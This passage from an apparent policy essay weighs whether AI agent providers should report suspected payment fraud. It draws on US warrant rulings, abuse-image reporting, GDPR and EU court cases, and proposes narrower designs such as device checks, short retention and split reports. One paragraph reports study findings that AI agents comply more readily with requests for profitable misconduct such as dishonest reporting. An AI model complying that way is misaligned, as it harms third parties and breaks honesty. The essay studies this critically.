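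A private clearing house for reports about agents, perhaps modelled on the role of the heads of French bar associations, could face the same objection. It would also matter whether a person at the provider had read the conversation. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), the Ninth Circuit held that the police needed a warrant to open files that Google's software had flagged but no employee had viewed. The Fifth and Sixth Circuits have ruled differently in similar cases.

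The arrangement suits abuse images better than fraud. An abuse image is illegal whoever holds it, and software can match a known copy exactly, but whether the instruction "use this card" is legal depends on what the cardholder agreed to. Reports about images can also be wrong. In 2022 the *New York Times* reported on a San Francisco father who had photographed a medical problem on his young son's body for a doctor. Google's software flagged the pictures, and Google reported him. The police cleared him, but Google refused to restore his account.

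Congress could still copy the basic structure by requiring a report only when the provider actually knows of a fraud, with no duty to look for one. Providers would then have a reason not to look, the same weakness as in liability for knowingly helping. This is less of a problem in child protection because platforms have strong reputational reasons to search, whereas their reasons to search for payment fraud are weaker.

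### What an agent's log reveals

An agent's log can hold much more than a bank record. For example, if a woman asks an agent to buy a pregnancy test without her husband finding out, the log can include her wish to keep the purchase from him.

| | Bank record | Agent's log |
|---|---|---|
| What she bought | $14 at a pharmacy | A pregnancy test |
| Why it went to her office | Nothing | Her husband might open the parcel at home |
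| What else she considered | Nothing | The products and shops she compared |
| What she did not buy | Nothing | An appointment at a clinic, which she looked up and left |

The log may also contain screenshots and whatever the agent read in her email or calendar. Much of this is about people who never used the agent. Her husband has not agreed to any company's terms, yet the log includes a suspicion about how he would behave.

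Powell's warning in *Shultz* therefore applies with more force to agents than to banks. An agent's log may contain, in writing, beliefs and relationships that an investigator could only guess at from a bank statement. The log can also clear people. A student's message to her mother about the laptop would show that she had permission, which no bank record could do. That is a good reason to let users produce their own logs, but a weaker one for letting the government collect everyone's.

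Users may also avoid asking legitimate questions if they think the provider reports suspicious ones. A user might not ask whether a debt collector's letter is genuine or, after finding strange charges on her account, how card testing works. This harm is easy to overlook because nobody can count the questions users do not ask.

### European rules on purpose and retention

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to collect personal data for specified purposes, use no more than those purposes need, and keep the data in identifiable form no longer than necessary. An agent provider that collected a user's instruction so that it could buy headphones cannot freely reuse that instruction for an unrelated purpose.

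The GDPR's recitals, which guide its interpretation, recognise a legitimate interest in processing personal data when this is strictly necessary to prevent fraud. They also accept that a company may report possible crimes to the authorities. But the GDPR limits who may process data about criminal offences, which could restrict a shared list of suspected fraudsters. A provider that counted failed payments would face much less legal risk than one that kept every conversation in case it later proved useful.

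A national law could compel more, but it would have to be necessary and proportionate. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice struck down a directive that made telecoms companies keep data about everyone's calls and messages, though not their contents, for between six months and two years. The court objected partly because the directive applied to people with no link to serious crime. A rule requiring agents' instructions to be kept for five years would cover contents too, although its defenders could point out that EU law already makes banks keep customer records for that long.

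The court was more flexible about air passengers in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022). It let governments screen passenger data for terrorism and serious crime, within limits. They could not keep every passenger's data for five years, but could keep data beyond six months where there was objective evidence of a risk. They could not use self-learning systems that changed the screening criteria on their own, and a person had to review each match. A law on agent fraud would probably need at least similar protections, and most card fraud is less serious than the crimes that justified this screening. The EU's ban on general monitoring would be another obstacle if it covers agents.

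### The case for reporting

Refusing to serve a thief protects only the provider that refuses. The thief keeps the stolen card numbers, the cardholders do not know they need new cards, and the next provider has no warning. A prompt report can change all of this. FinCEN's fast-recovery programme, which depended on prompt reports, froze about half the money reported to it in 2025.

Providers may also be the only witnesses to a crime. If a user pastes in thirty card numbers and writes that they are stolen, each bank will see at most one small charge, and the provider would find it difficult to defend its silence to the cardholders. Professional confidentiality has exceptions in comparable cases. Since *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), therapists in California have had to take reasonable steps to protect a person whom a patient seriously threatens with violence. That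 duty concerns violence rather than money, but it shows that a confidential relationship can survive a narrow exception.

Reporting also has some experimental support. In *Whistleblowers can contain the unethical externalities of human-AI delegation*, Purcell, Köbis and colleagues cite earlier findings that people ask AI agents for profitable misconduct more readily than they ask human agents, and that AI agents are more likely to comply. In their own experiment, 600 people told an agent how strongly to put profit before accuracy when reporting dice rolls, at a possible cost to a charity. They conclude that third-party observers can contain the harm. However, dice games have small stakes and a known right answer, whereas an observer in the card example would not know whether the mother had agreed.

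These arguments support reporting in clear cases, but not a duty to report everything that looks odd. Banks tend to file needless reports because they face heavy penalties for missing a report and none for filing one that wasn't needed. A needless report about an agent's user could disclose far more about an innocent person than a bank's report does.

### Narrower designs

A check on the user's device discloses the least. Software on the phone could count the cards she tries and stop payments after the fifth failure, without sending the conversation to anyone. This could work even in an encrypted service. But a thief controls the phone and may be able to disable the check, so the wallet company should enforce the same limit on its side.

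A device that also reports its owner creates a risk of surveillance. In 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would compare photos bound for its cloud storage with known abuse images, and that an employee would review the matches only after there were about 30. Security researchers objected that governments could later demand searches for other material. Apple dropped the plan in 2022. Governments could make the same demand of a fraud check, since software that recognises stolen cards in a conversation could as easily recognise a political donation.

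Keeping data only briefly limits what anyone can demand later, but fraud is often discovered late. A cardholder may not dispute a charge until a statement arrives weeks afterwards. The provider could therefore delete conversations after perhaps 30 days and keep a small payment record for longer, containing the order number, the time, the shop and a code for the card. Investigators with a particular suspect can ask the provider to preserve that person's data while they seek a court order. American law already provides for such requests, for an initial 90 days. Providers should not promise deletion too firmly, because a court can override it. In May 2025, a judge in the *New York Times* copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that it would otherwise have deleted, and the order remained in force until September.

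Human review would catch some absurd accusations before they left the company, but it would be expensive. If software flagged one in 10,000 of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, reviewers would have 120,000 cases a week. At ten minutes each, that is 20,000 hours of work, or 500 people working full time. They would read private conversations, nearly all of them probably from honest users. The company could reduce both the cost and the intrusion by counting a user's payment cards and failed payments first, and opening conversations only when the counts look suspicious. Even trained reviewers can make the wrong decision, as Tumbler Ridge showed.

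A warrant requirement could then split the report in two. The provider would send the authorities the payment record and a short reason, such as "thirty cards in one hour, 26 declined", and hold the conversation until a judge approved its release. If someone's life were in danger, the provider could disclose more immediately. The requirement would slow the police somewhat in fraud cases, but the provider could meanwhile alert the issuing banks, which can block the cards without learning what else the user asked the agent to do.

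Providers should publish how many users they reported, how many of those reports a person reviewed first, and how many turned out to be wrong, so that outsiders can judge whether the system works. The number of reports means little by itself. According to the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, Irish police received 4,192 referrals from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in 2020, of which 852 turned out to be actual child abuse material and 471 were false positives. Only the police and the courts know how many reports were wrong, so the law would have to require them to tell providers the outcomes, which American agencies have largely failed to do for banks.
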